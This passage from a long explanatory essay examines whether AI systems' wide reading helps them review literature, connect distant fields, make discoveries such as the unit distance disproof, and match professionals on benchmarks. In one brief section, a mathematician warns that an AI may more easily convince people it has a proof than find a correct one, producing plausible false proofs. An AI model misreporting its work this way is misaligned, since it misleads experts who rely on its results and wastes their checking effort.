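| NotebookLM | 4.2 | 3.4 | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| Codex | 3.7 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| Claude | 4.3 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 2.5 |

Both reviewers rated every tool higher for accuracy than for insight, but Reviewer A scored Claude's review almost the same on both. Across all the qualities, Reviewer A gave Claude's review 4.32 and Reviewer B gave it 2.82. Two reviewers are too few to show whose ratings were more typical.

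The instructions probably made the reviews duller, because they required a source and page for every claim, forbade the tools to present repeated but unsupported claims as fact, and did not reward good interpretation. The reviewers also did not rate a human-written review under the same conditions, and a severe reader like Reviewer B might have given one a 3, so it is unclear how far short of a specialist the tools fell.

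Only an expert would notice some of the errors. One review described a current of warm air as bringing cooler air. All three reviews were too confident about what researchers agree on, and NotebookLM claimed "absolute consensus" on one point although the instructions had warned against this. NotebookLM also attributed a sentence to an article that actually came from a referee's comment on the manuscript.

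The tools did better at suggesting what to study next. Codex and Claude both proposed work close to what the 2025 review had recommended, such as tracing where the air comes from across many events and studying plumes that produce no storms. This is modest evidence against the common view, shared by King (2026) in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, that people are still better at identifying important questions. The evidence is weaker because the tools had received a list of themes, several of which reflected the review's focus.

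The comparison with people most favourable to AI comes from OpenScholar, a system that answers research questions by searching 45 million open-access papers. It drafts an answer, criticises the draft, searches for whatever is missing and revises. In *OpenScholar*, Asai, He and colleagues (2024) had 16 scientists compare its answers with 108 written by doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers. The scientists preferred OpenScholar's answer 51% of the time when it used a small model with 8 billion parameters, and 70% of the time when it used GPT-4o. They preferred the answer from GPT-4o without the search system only 32% of the time.

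OpenScholar's answers were at least twice as long as the human ones, which might have impressed the scientists judging them. But when the researchers cut the GPT-4o version's answers to about the length of the human ones, the scientists still preferred them or called a tie 75% of the time, compared with 77% at full length. OpenScholar's main advantage was that it covered more of the literature.

However, the human writers had spent about an hour on each answer, far less than a specialist's review takes. The judges spent about five minutes on each comparison, enough to notice wide coverage but not to check many claims. *Nature* published the study in February 2026 with similar results, and Nature Asia's *Computer science* (2026) reports the researchers' warning that such systems can't fully automate the work. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which built OpenScholar with the University of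 Washington, has since developed successors that search in more steps and write longer reports (Ai2, *Now in Nature*, 2026).

More experienced writers did better against AI. In the study by Lozano and colleagues, ten headache specialists, averaging almost 22 years in medicine, each wrote a summary of 200 to 300 words on one clinical question. Three AI models answered the same questions. Each specialist then judged all four summaries for each of five other questions, without knowing who had written which.

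The specialists ranked the human summary first in 26 of 50 judgements, when chance would give about 12. But the human summaries' scores were not significantly different from those of the best model, a version of Claude Sonnet. The two scored 9.14 and 9.12 out of 10 for correctness, while for usefulness the human summaries scored 8.14 and the model's 7.34. One doctor recognised the human summary but thought GPT-4o's might be more useful because it gave doses.

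The AI summaries date from early 2025, and the models had only the papers' abstracts. Newer models with full texts would probably do better, particularly on the clinical details that doctors wanted. But the doctors also liked how the human summaries interpreted the evidence for a reader with a patient to treat and warned when it was too early to draw a conclusion. The human summaries stood out for this, and access to more text might not help models match them.

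### Predicting results without a review

A model can also use a literature without writing about it. In 2024, Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues published BrainBench, a test made from abstracts of recent neuroscience papers. Each item pairs an original abstract with a version whose results have been changed but still sound plausible, and the task is to pick the original. Language models averaged 81.4% correct, and 171 neuroscientists averaged 63.4%.

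The models did not explain their choices. The researchers measured how surprising each version was to a model, using a quantity called perplexity:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i\right)$$

Here *n* is the number of tokens in the abstract and *p<sub>i</sub>* is the probability the model gave to the *i*th token. The version with the lower perplexity counted as the model's answer.

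Suppose an abstract says that rats did worse in a maze after researchers damaged a part of the brain they use for navigation. A model trained on hundreds of similar studies will assign a higher probability to "worse" than to "better". Pretraining has already combined those studies into the model's predictions of the next word, so it doesn't need to look them up, compare them or identify the best ones. The models also used the rest of the abstract, since they did much worse when given only the passages that differed.

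This is a real benefit of wide reading, but it may not require anything like 15 trillion tokens. Luo, Sun and Love later trained a small model, with 124 million parameters, on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience papers alone. It roughly matched the human experts, though the larger models did better. A person reading eight hours a day would still need more than 23 years to read the 1.3 billion tokens.

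The test measures how well a model predicts what a paper reported, whether or not the paper was right. If a field tends to publish positive results that later fail to hold up, a model that has learned this pattern will score well. A reviewer, by contrast, needs to notice when a result is too convenient. Still, if a model rates a reported result as unlikely, that could be a useful reason to look at the study more closely.

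### Automating a systematic review

Systematic reviews guide much of medicine. Reviewers follow fixed rules to try to find and assess all the studies on a question. They screen thousands of search results, extract data from qualifying studies and combine the findings. Published results on how well AI does this vary widely. Al Kalbani and colleagues cite a survey by Lieberum and colleagues of 37 studies, in which language models were judged promising for such work in 54% of the studies and not in 22%. Romanov and colleagues cite work by Clark and colleagues in which AI searches missed 68 to 96% of the relevant studies, and models extracted 4 to 31% of the data wrongly.

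The most impressive results come from otto-SR, a system that Cao, Arora and colleagues described in 2025. In screening, it kept 96.7% of the studies that belonged in a review, while pairs of human reviewers kept 81.7%. It extracted data with 93.1% accuracy, compared with 79.7% for people.

The team then used otto-SR to repeat and update 12 reviews from Cochrane, an organisation known for rigorous medical reviews. This took two days, and the team estimated that people would have needed about 12 working years. In a typical review, the system wrongly excluded no studies and found two that the original reviewers had probably missed. In three of the reviews, the additions changed whether a main finding was statistically significant.

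The developers ran this evaluation themselves, and the estimated hours saved would shrink once somebody checked the output. The system also worked from the results of database searches designed by people, so it avoided much of what made the Spanish plume tools fail. But screening and extraction take up much of a reviewer's time, and the human error rates suggest that tired people are not especially good at them.

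### Where more reading helps

Reading many articles helps most when a model can handle each one separately by following written rules. Many copies can then screen articles or extract data in parallel, treating the thousandth article as carefully as the first. Skarlinski and colleagues used PaperQA2 in a similar way to check the claims in 93 biology papers against the rest of the literature, which few people would have the patience to do. It flagged an average of 2.34 contradictions per paper, and experts agreed with 70% of those they reviewed.

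Developers can also use the extra reading capacity to have AI read the same papers repeatedly. Romanov and colleagues had seven models judge five times each whether ten papers on laboratory-grown brain tissue met 23 reporting standards. In cases where two human reviewers agreed with each other, the model's answer matched theirs 93.2% of the time when all five runs agreed, but only 55.2% of the time when the runs split three to two. A specialist could therefore concentrate on the cases where the runs disagree. Combining the votes of five different models worked better than running one model five times, probably because different models make different mistakes.

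Neither method helps much when the mistake is in the literature. Several of the 102 plume articles describe the plume as warm and moist, although the term originally meant the dry layer above the moist air. One of the AI reviews repeated the wrong description, even though all three tools had cited the 1968 article that first described the mechanism. Wide reading can reveal the conflict, and Claude listed it among the problems researchers should resolve. But choosing between the descriptions requires judging which article to trust, and the number of articles on each side is a poor guide.

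## Does wide reading help AI systems connect distant fields?

A literature review brings together papers on the same subject. Wide reading should help more when the useful papers come from different fields, because a specialist in one field may never read journals from another.

Suppose human knowledge consisted of 10,000 ideas, divided equally among 100 specialties. There would be about 50 million pairs of ideas, and only 1% would fall within a single specialty. A reader who knew every field could consider the other 99%. Nearly all of those pairs would be worthless, though, so this reader would also need a way to tell which ones deserve a closer look.

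### Fish oil and Raynaud's disease

The classic example of a link between distant fields dates from 1986, when Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's disease. In this condition, cold makes the small blood vessels in the fingers and toes tighten too much, turning the skin white and numb.

*EpiphaNet*, a paper about a later search tool, describes Swanson's search. In the medical literature on Raynaud's, Swanson found a few reports that patients had thicker blood than usual and stiffer red blood cells. He then searched for articles on those properties of blood that did not mention Raynaud's. Some of them reported that eating fish oil made blood thinner and red cells more flexible. The two groups of articles did not cite each other, and nobody had published the idea that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's.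 King says such gaps exist because no human can read and combine all the relevant papers.

Doctors at Albany Medical College then tested fish oil on 32 patients. *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) reports that each patient was randomly assigned to take fish oil or olive oil, and that the fish-oil group took 12 capsules a day. The doctors concluded that fish oil may help patients tolerate cold and delay attacks, as Swanson (1989) reported in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources of New Knowledge*. The trial was small, but it was the first real test of the hypothesis and supported it. Swanson found other links in the same way, including one between magnesium and migraine, according to *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining*.

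Finding candidate links was much easier than choosing among them. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships*, from 2004, describes a program that listed everything connected to Raynaud's through some third thing and ranked the results by the number of shared connections. Fish oil, the link Swanson had proposed, came 1,025th, so someone working down the list would have had to consider over a thousand other ideas first. Magnesium, his proposal for migraine, came 166th on the equivalent list. A more elaborate ranking method put them lower still, at 1,512th and 458th.

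### Why the gaps grow

*A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* attributes unnoticed links to specialisation, since each scientist sees only part of the literature. Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'*, gives evidence that specialisation is increasing. He argues that because people are born knowing nothing and learn at a limited rate, each generation of inventors must study for longer or learn about less as knowledge accumulates, and that those who learn about less need to work in teams.

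Jones looked for these changes in 2.1 million American patents from 1975 to 1999. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33. Solo inventors became less likely to change fields between patents, which he reads as a 6% increase in specialisation per decade. The average age at first invention rose by about eight months per decade.

Jones also compared fields by how much earlier work lay behind each patent, counting the patents it cited, the patents those cited, and so on. In fields with more earlier work, teams were larger and inventors changed fields less often. Drug patents had an average of 2.91 inventors, compared with 1.41 for amusement devices. But inventors made their first invention at about age 29 in nearly every field. Jones argues that few people would enter a field that required many more years of study for the same income, so inventors in fields with more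 to learn specialize more narrowly instead of studying much longer.

The measures are rough. Jones could find birth dates for only about a quarter of the inventors he looked up, and they were not a random sample. The figures on changing fields cover only inventors who worked alone and applied for another patent within three years. The increase in team size is the most solid result, because it appeared in all 36 technical categories he examined.

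A language model largely avoids this trade-off. One training run covers every field, and copying the weights passes on everything the model learned, whereas a retiring chemist can't pass her knowledge on to a student in an afternoon. But people can also get around the problem by forming teams of specialists from different fields, so the fair comparison is between a model and a team. A team's weakness is that someone must first suspect that the fields are relevant to each other.

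### Dwarkesh's question

If wide reading is so useful, models that have read nearly everything should have found many links like Swanson's. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2023, Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, why models had not found a single one. Patel argued that a moderately intelligent person who had memorised so much would notice when two things cause the same symptom, and might find a cure as a result.

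Amodei agreed that models were ahead of people in knowledge and said he had no real answer. He guessed that a discovery requires both the connections and a fairly high level of skill, which models did not yet have. He expected biology to suit them best because a biologist needs to know many facts, while a physicist needs to think up a formula.

The economist Alex Tabarrok joked in 2023 that models had probably already made discoveries by connecting distant fields, but nobody had asked them. He was less sure by February 2025, when he wrote in Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh's Question* that Dwarkesh had still heard no good answers. Two AI safety researchers, Abram Demski and Cole Wyeth, discussed whether anyone could name a confirmed new insight from a language model that had helped a scientific project. Wyeth predicted that nobody could, while Demski thought it plausible that somebody would.

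In *LLM Daydreaming*, the essayist Gwern attributed language models' difficulty connecting distant fields to two missing abilities. A model's weights don't change as it works, so it can't build on its earlier thoughts, and it doesn't think when nobody is using it. While resting or walking, people often have ideas about things they weren't trying to think about. Gwern proposed imitating this with a program that picks two ideas at random, has one model look for a connection and another judge whether it is interesting, and saves the good connections for later combinations.

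Cost is the obstacle to considering every pair of ideas. At one cent per pair, the 50 million pairs among 10,000 ideas would cost $500,000, and the pairs among a million ideas would cost $5 billion. Gwern guesses that such background thinking could make a model's work up to twenty times as expensive. He also doubts that skipping unlikely pairs to save money would be safe, because those may be the valuable ones.

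In January 2026, Kevin Weil, who leads OpenAI's work on science, told *MIT Technology Review* that he didn't think models were ready to make a game-changing discovery, but that they were good at finding forgotten solutions and connections between fields. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Science Chief Says LLMs Aren't Ready For Novel Discoveries* (2026) summarises the interview. The statistician Nikita Zhivotovskiy criticised models for mostly combining existing results, sometimes wrongly, though Swanson also combined existing results.

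### Joining two facts

Researchers have studied a much simpler form of the ability to make connections. Suppose a model learns from one document that Anna Lind's doctor is Omar Reyes, and from another that Reyes was born in Quito. To say where Anna Lind's doctor was born, it has to combine these facts.

Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Owain Evans trained Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts of this kind. When the models had learned the two facts from separate documents, they did no better than guessing if they had to answer immediately, but much better if they could write down the intermediate step first. They could also sometimes answer immediately when one of the two facts was a real one they knew from pretraining.

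The network's structure probably explains this. A model's calculations pass through its layers once for each token. If the model identifies the doctor only in a late layer, the calculation may already have passed the layers that hold his birthplace. Writing "Omar Reyes" lets it start again from the first layer with the name in its input. Newer models are better at answering without writing out the intermediate step. In January 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, reported that Gemini 3 Pro could immediately answer about 60% of two-step questions about real facts and about a third of three-step questions.

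Models can also combine information from many training documents. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Johannes Treutlein, Dami Choi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on statements about the distance between a city identified only by a number and cities the models knew. No single statement was enough to identify the city. Afterwards the models could often identify it as Paris and answer questions about it without writing out any reasoning. In another test, a model trained only on inputs and outputs of an unknown function could write down the function's definition. The ability was unreliable, particularly in the weaker model and with more complicated patterns.

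These tests are far easier than Swanson's problem. A question about Anna Lind's doctor makes clear exactly which two facts the model needs to look up, and every statement about the mystery city includes the same number. Swanson started with only a disease and had no indication that he should look up blood thickness or that the answer would involve fish.

### A problem about dots on a page

In May 2026 a language model made a connection that experts had missed for decades. OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved the unit distance conjecture, posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Nine mathematicians checked and simplified the proof, and each commented on it in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). Their paper is a good guide to how much of the success came from wide knowledge.

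The problem, from 1946, is how many pairs of dots can be exactly one unit apart when there are *n* dots on a flat page. Dots in a row at unit spacing give *n* − 1 pairs. A square grid gives about 2*n*, because each dot has four neighbours and each pair involves two dots.

Erdős found that a grid has more pairs of dots one unit apart if a longer distance counts as the unit. On a grid of whole numbers, two dots are √65 apart if the squares of the horizontal and vertical steps between them add up to 65. This works for steps of 1 and 8 and for steps of 4 and 7. The steps can go in either order and in any direction, so each dot that isn't too near the edge has 16 partners at this distance. If we shrink the grid until √65 becomes one unit, *n* dots form nearly 8*n* pairs one unit apart.

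The number 65 works well because of how it factorises. Erdős's construction can be described with Gaussian integers, numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. Each of these numbers is a dot on the grid. Among them, some ordinary primes split into two factors:

$$5 = (2+i)(2-i), \qquad 13 = (3+2i)(3-2i)$$

Multiplying one factor of 5 by one factor of 13 always gives a dot at distance √65 from zero. There are four ways to choose the factors, and rotating each result by quarter turns gives all 16 dots.

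Every further prime of this kind doubles the number of choices. But the primes get larger, and so does their product, which means the grid has to grow too. With *k* primes there are 2<sup>*k*</sup> choices, and the product is very roughly *k<sup>k</sup>*, which is also about how many dots the grid needs. So

$$n \approx k^k \quad \text{and} \quad 2^k = n^{\ln 2 / \ln k}$$

The exponent ln 2 / ln *k* shrinks towards zero as *k* grows. The average number of partners per dot therefore rises without limit, but more slowly than any fixed power of *n*. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do fundamentally better. The best proven upper bound, from 1984, is much higher, at about *n*<sup>4/3</sup> pairs, so his conjecture could still have been false.

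### How the model beat the grid

The model replaced the Gaussian integers with numbers from more complicated systems called number fields. The degree of a number field is the number of ordinary fractions needed to specify one of its numbers. The Gaussian system has degree two, since each number has an *a* and a *b*. In a field of higher degree, a single prime can split into many more factors. Alon and colleagues use the prime 101, which splits into *f* pairs of factors in suitable fields of degree 2*f*. The number of choices doubles each time *f* increases by one, without needing a larger prime.

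The proof treats each number in the field as a point with *f* coordinates, each of which is a position on a plane. It takes all the points whose coordinates stay within a fixed limit and keeps only one coordinate of each, which gives a set of points on a flat page. In the fields it uses, a number that has size 1 in one coordinate has size 1 in all of them. Adding such a number to a point moves it exactly one unit in every coordinate, so the new point often stays within the limit and forms a pair with the old one.

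High degree normally brings costs that could cancel this gain. The numbers in the field may spread too far apart, and many of the choices may not correspond to an actual number. Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich proved in the 1960s that there are endless sequences of fields in which these costs stay under control. The collection then has at most *A<sup>f</sup>* points and at least roughly *B<sup>f</sup>* unit pairs, where *A* and *B* stay the same as the degree grows and *B* is the larger. It follows that

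$$\text{pairs} \ge \text{points}^{\,\ln B / \ln A}$$

This exponent is greater than one and doesn't shrink, which Erdős had thought impossible. The mathematician Will Sawin later showed that it can be as high as 1.014. Even with that exponent, the number of dots has to grow by a factor of about 10<sup>71</sup> for the average dot to have ten times as many partners. Nobody will draw these arrangements, but the result matters because it helps mathematicians understand the problem.

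### What the discovery required

Thomas Bloom, who studies Erdős's problems and had put this one on a list of the ten best a month earlier, thinks people missed the answer because a good mathematician would have had to meet four conditions at once:

1. She spends a lot of time on the problem.
2. She seriously tries to disprove the conjecture, although Erdős always said he believed it.
3. She thinks it worthwhile to extend Erdős's construction to other number fields, and keeps at it.
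4. She knows enough about the relevant number theory to see that existing theorems provide the fields she needs.

Only the knowledge of number theory comes from wide reading. The rest is attention, willingness to doubt the conjecture, and persistence.

Jacob Tsimerman's experience supports this interpretation. Tsimerman, an expert in number theory, had briefly tried to disprove the conjecture using number fields of bounded degree. He had thought of letting the degree grow, but he considered this a "very scary dynamic" that takes a lot of time and often fails. There are also many ways to set up such a construction, and a mathematician can easily lose track of what is going on. He gave up, although he had the knowledge and roughly the right idea. He suggests that AI systems may have an edge because they can keep working in such difficult territory for longer without becoming overwhelmed.

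Sawin explains why the right approach looked unpromising. The natural way to extend Erdős's grid is to choose one new number field and take more and more of its numbers, but this gives the same result as the Gaussian integers, whichever field one chooses. A mathematician who tried a few fields would see no improvement and so have no reason to try an infinite sequence of them.

The model did use its reading, though. Victor Wang, another of the nine, thinks from its written reasoning that it probably drew on work by Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna, who study the fields it needed. Arul Shankar reports that it went quickly through ideas from many areas of mathematics and spent most of its effort looking for a counterexample. When it reached the crucial idea, it worked out the proof methodically. A mathematician who had never heard of the fields it needed could have been just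 as persistent and still failed.

Melanie Matchett Wood believes that people with the right expertise, if gathered and asked to look for a counterexample, would have found it in about the time they spent studying the AI's proof. Nobody had a reason to gather them. Her claim is hypothetical and made with hindsight, but it fits Jones's account of specialists. The necessary knowledge was spread across several people who had no reason to talk about dots on a page, and Shankar and Wood had never heard of the problem.

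The result also helps to judge the answers to Dwarkesh's question. As far as OpenAI has disclosed, the model had no background process for pairing random ideas and its weights did not change as it worked, so it apparently found the connection without either of the abilities that Gwern thought were missing. Tabarrok's joke holds up better, because the model made the discovery when somebody gave it the problem and let it reason at length, not spontaneously after reading the papers in pretraining. Amodei's answer fits too, since the theorems had been in print for decades and it was mainly the models' skill that changed after 2023, which owes much to reinforcement learning.

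### How hard was it?

Timothy Gowers, who won the Fields Medal, mathematics' best-known prize, first thought that the model had proved the conjecture. He spent an evening wondering whether mathematicians would soon be finished, and was relieved to learn that the model had instead found a counterexample. He could imagine a computer finding one by trying many things and getting lucky, whereas a proof would probably have needed a major new idea.

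To make the difference more precise, he suggests measuring how many hints an expert would need to reconstruct a proof. Imagine a book that gives a short code to each common hint, so that a whole set of hints takes *k* binary digits. Someone without the hints could try all the possible codes, so the difficulty is about

$$2^k + t$$

where *t* is the time needed to finish the proof once the hints are known. Ten digits of hints mean about a thousand combinations to try, and twenty mean about a million.

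Gowers thinks that finding the unit distance proof takes few hints. One would be to look for a counterexample. That hint can be written as a single digit, but it should count for more because hardly anyone believed a counterexample existed. Another would be to build on Erdős's grid. Sawin suggested a third, to try fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes small. Gowers suspects that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's 2010 proof on a related distance problem would need many more hints, because it relied on several surprising ideas.

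He tentatively concludes that AI has a clear advantage on a certain style of problem. It can draw on an enormous amount of mathematics and spend time on unlikely ideas, as long as the proof isn't too complex. He doesn't expect that limit to last, and thinks AI will soon solve problems that are hard to dismiss as easier than they looked. He would also have recommended the paper for the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, without hesitation.

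Shankar puts less weight on the lack of new theory and considers the idea original and ingenious. Bloom, who takes a middle position, says the proof shows that number theory is more relevant to geometry than people suspected, but contains no new geometric tools. He adds that the human mathematicians improved the proof considerably.

### Counting the failures

Daniel Litt, who checked the unit distance proof for OpenAI, notes that mathematicians pick a few questions out of curiosity and try to understand them deeply, while the best independent AI results have come from running a model on whole lists of problems and seeing which ones it solves. OpenAI found the proof this way, while testing the model on a collection of Erdős problems.

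One famous success from a long list of problems is weak evidence of how often the method works. Epoch AI provided a better measure in September 2026, when it ran GPT-6 Astra on 68 open Erdős problems with a fixed budget for each. The model solved two, or about 3%. The problems were probably harder than average, because those that earlier models had solved were no longer open, and a larger budget might have produced more solutions. Still, the low success rate shows that vast knowledge of mathematics is rarely enough to solve such problems.

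Two solutions may be well worthwhile if failures are easy to recognise, but Wood warns that failures are often hard to spot. The published result leaves out every time an AI wrongly claimed to have a proof, and she thinks it will often be easier for an AI to convince people that it has a proof than to find a correct one. If each of the 66 failures had come with a plausible but false proof, experts would have had to check 68 proofs to find the two correct ones.

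Litt suspects that many more well-known problems have short, clever solutions that people have overlooked, either because they believed the wrong thing or because the solution uses ideas from an unfamiliar area. He expects fewer in his own field, algebraic geometry, where progress usually requires new theory and where AI had made little difference by May.

Differences in attention may also explain some of the unevenness between fields. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, notes that AI has sped up some kinds of discovery far more than others. Mert Yuksekgonul and colleagues reported in January that a simple model had improved on the best known results for all five optimisation problems they tried, at very little cost. METR is puzzled that such a cheap method hasn't sped up progress in general. One possible reason is that people spend much more on using AI in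 some fields than in others. For example, they have paid for an enormous amount of AI time to search for security flaws in software, where discoveries have grown most.

### Who made the connection?

It can be hard to tell whether a model found a link itself. In September 2026, Anthropic said its model Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, Reuters reported. A research group in Copenhagen then told *The New York Times* that it had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

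If the findings the group shared were already in the training data or context window of the Claude that Anthropic's researchers used, Claude may have repeated the group's discovery. If they weren't, the two groups may have reached similar results independently, which happens often in science. Outsiders can't tell which happened from Claude's answer, because it would read much the same either way. They would need records of the conversations and the training data.

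The unit distance proof raised a milder version of the problem. The model's paper did not properly cite earlier work with closely related ideas. Wood says that when a person leaves out such work, colleagues assume the person didn't know about it and had the idea independently. Nobody can assume this of a model that has probably read all of it. So wide reading helps a model make connections, but it also makes the model's originality harder to establish.

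RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (2025) predicted that experts would struggle to agree on what counts as a discovery by AI. This difficulty is smallest in mathematics, where everyone can at least agree on whether a problem was open and whether the proof is correct.

### From an idea to a result

In most fields, a new connection is only a suggestion until someone tries it. In 2024, Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto asked 49 researchers in language technology to each write a research proposal, and had a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet write proposals on the same topics. Other researchers scored the proposals without knowing which were which, and rated the AI's ideas as more novel, at 5.64 out of 10 compared with 4.84 for the experts'.

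The model's breadth had limits even here. The team generated 4,000 ideas for each topic, and all but about 200 were near-repeats of others.

In a second study, published in 2025, Si, Hashimoto and Yang recruited 43 researchers to carry out the projects. Each received an AI or a human idea at random, spent more than 100 hours on it and wrote a short paper. When reviewers scored the papers, scores for novelty, excitement and effectiveness had fallen much more for the AI ideas than for the human ones. The AI ideas lost their original lead, and the human ideas now scored higher on many measures.

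With 43 projects, the second study is too small to show which kind of idea was better in the end, and the AI ideas came from a model that is now more than two years old. But it does show that the first ratings were misleading. Reviewers can judge from a proposal whether an idea sounds new, but experiments may reveal that the method doesn't work or that a simpler one does just as well. Testing the 43 ideas took more than 4,300 hours of skilled work, and a model can write far more than 43 ideas in a day.

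## Do AI systems match experts in professional work?

Research ideas from an AI can look better in a proposal than after testing. Exam scores can also make a model look better at professional work than it is. Models now answer many questions that otherwise only specialists can answer, but they still fail most freelance projects, and people who ask them for help don't always do better than people who use a search engine.

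### An exam for specialists

By early 2025, leading models scored over 90% on MMLU, a popular multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, so it could no longer distinguish between them well. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) introduced a harder test of 2,500 questions from specialists in dozens of subjects. Each question has one clear answer that is easy to check but hard to find quickly online. The organisers mostly kept questions that leading models at the time had got wrong, so the first scores were bound to be low.

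Scores have risen quickly since then. *ReThinker* (2026) reports that GPT-4 and Claude 3 scored under 10%, and that Grok 4, released in July 2025, scored about 25%. Google reported 37.5% for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. Anthropic reported about 57% for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and about 65% when it could use web search and other tools. Stronger models have come out since, so the best score is probably higher now.

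*ReThinker* puts human experts above 90%, which can only refer to specialists answering questions in their own fields. Even for them, that figure may be too high, because in 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that published evidence contradicted the official answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions. Probably no single person could score 57% on an exam that covers more than 100 subjects. If expertise meant answering specialists' questions in all of them, models would already be ahead of everyone, largely because they have read so widely.

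Questions like these suit a system that learns from text. Of the 2,158 text-only questions, 76% require a short exact answer and the rest are multiple-choice. Almost half are about mathematics. The person who wrote each question has already done part of an expert's job by choosing the relevant details and making sure an answer exists. A question about a rare disease might list the four symptoms that identify it, whereas a patient with the disease might talk mostly about her sore knee and not think the rash is worth mentioning.

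Short answers are also easy to mark automatically, so developers can give models practice on huge numbers of similar questions, as DeepSeek did with mathematics. They can't do this as easily with an architect's drawings, because a person has to check them. A mistake on an exam also affects only one answer, while a wrong figure on page 2 of a company's valuation may make every later page wrong.

### Office tasks and freelance projects

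*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) tested models on tasks from 44 occupations, including lawyers and accountants. These were the mostly computer-based occupations with the highest total earnings in each of the nine sectors that individually contribute over 5% of American GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, basing them on work they had done. Each task is a request, often with reference files, for a finished product such as a report, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. The average task takes a professional about seven hours.

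Other professionals from the same occupation then compared the models' products with the human ones without knowing which was which, spending over an hour on each pair. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at the time, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. The judges may sometimes have guessed which product came from a model, because OpenAI's models used a lot of dashes and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. Taste also mattered, since judges agreed with each other only 71% of the time. OpenAI has since reported scores of 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

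Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested AI models on whole freelance projects in *Remote Labor Index*. They collected 550, mostly from freelancers on the website Upwork, and kept 240. The projects include product designs, animated advertisements, floor plans, sound editing and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, though a few large ones raise the averages to 29 hours and $633.

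Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's. The AI succeeds if most of them think its work meets the client's brief at least as well as the freelancer's and that a reasonable client would accept it. At first the best system, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Nearly half of the AI deliverables were of poor quality, 18% contained corrupted files, and over a third were incomplete, such as an eight-second video for a client who had asked for eight minutes.

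The Center for AI Safety's newer *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% of the projects, or about 38 of them, Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported the top score as 16.1% in July. Better models explain only part of the rise, because the centre had also improved the models' working conditions. Each model now had up to 24 hours per project and more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI criticised its work until it accepted the work or the budget ran out.

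| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that people judged | 220 | 240 |
| Average time for a professional | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Question for the judges | Which product is better? | Is it as good as the freelancer's, and would a client accept it? |
| Best score at launch | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| Later score | 83% (GPT-5.4) | 15.8% (Fable 5) |

### Why the two scores differ so much

The gap between the GDPval and freelance results has little to do with which models were tested. GPT-5.2 won or tied 70.9% of its comparisons on GDPval but succeeded on only 2.5% of the freelance projects.

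The judging rules probably don't explain most of the difference in results either. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both compare the model's work with a professional's and count a match as a success. The Remote Labor Index is stricter because a client also has to find the work acceptable, whereas a GDPval judge can prefer the better of two poor reports. But a professional with 14 years' experience presumably rarely writes a poor report, so this would affect few comparisons.

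The Center for AI Safety found that models did no worse on freelance projects that had taken people longer, so length probably doesn't explain the difference in results, even though the freelance projects take about four times as long on average. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art or programming that would take a person hours, yet they fail at some jobs that a professional does quickly, such as writing down the notes of a piece of music.

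The kind of work better explains the difference in results. GDPval includes many documents that a model can produce largely by writing, while a large share of the freelance projects involve 3D models, drawings, video or sound. Mazeika and colleagues found that the early successes were mostly in sound and image work, report writing and code for interactive charts. Models often failed when they had to look at the result and fix it, for example in architecture and game development. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model of the room was crude and had no surface textures.

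An AI judge has the same weakness. The centre built one and adjusted it until it agreed with people about earlier models, but it then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people had accepted 6.25%. To catch the fake bathroom picture, a judge has to open and inspect the 3D file, which requires the software skills that the models lack.

Neither score measures the share of professional work that AI can do. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that the tasks in both tests are well defined and largely self-contained, so even a very high score wouldn't mean that a model could take over a whole profession. Lawyers, for example, spend much of their day finding out what the client wants.

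Employers can also test models on their own work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models jobs that staff at the research organisation Epoch AI do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects. They judged the results by the standards they expect of human work. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra came first, with 65% of the marks on average. Epoch also tested six models, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and none met its standard for an employee (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Epoch is one small organisation, but as with CL-bench, work that earns most of the marks can still miss something important.

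### Medical cases on paper and in conversation

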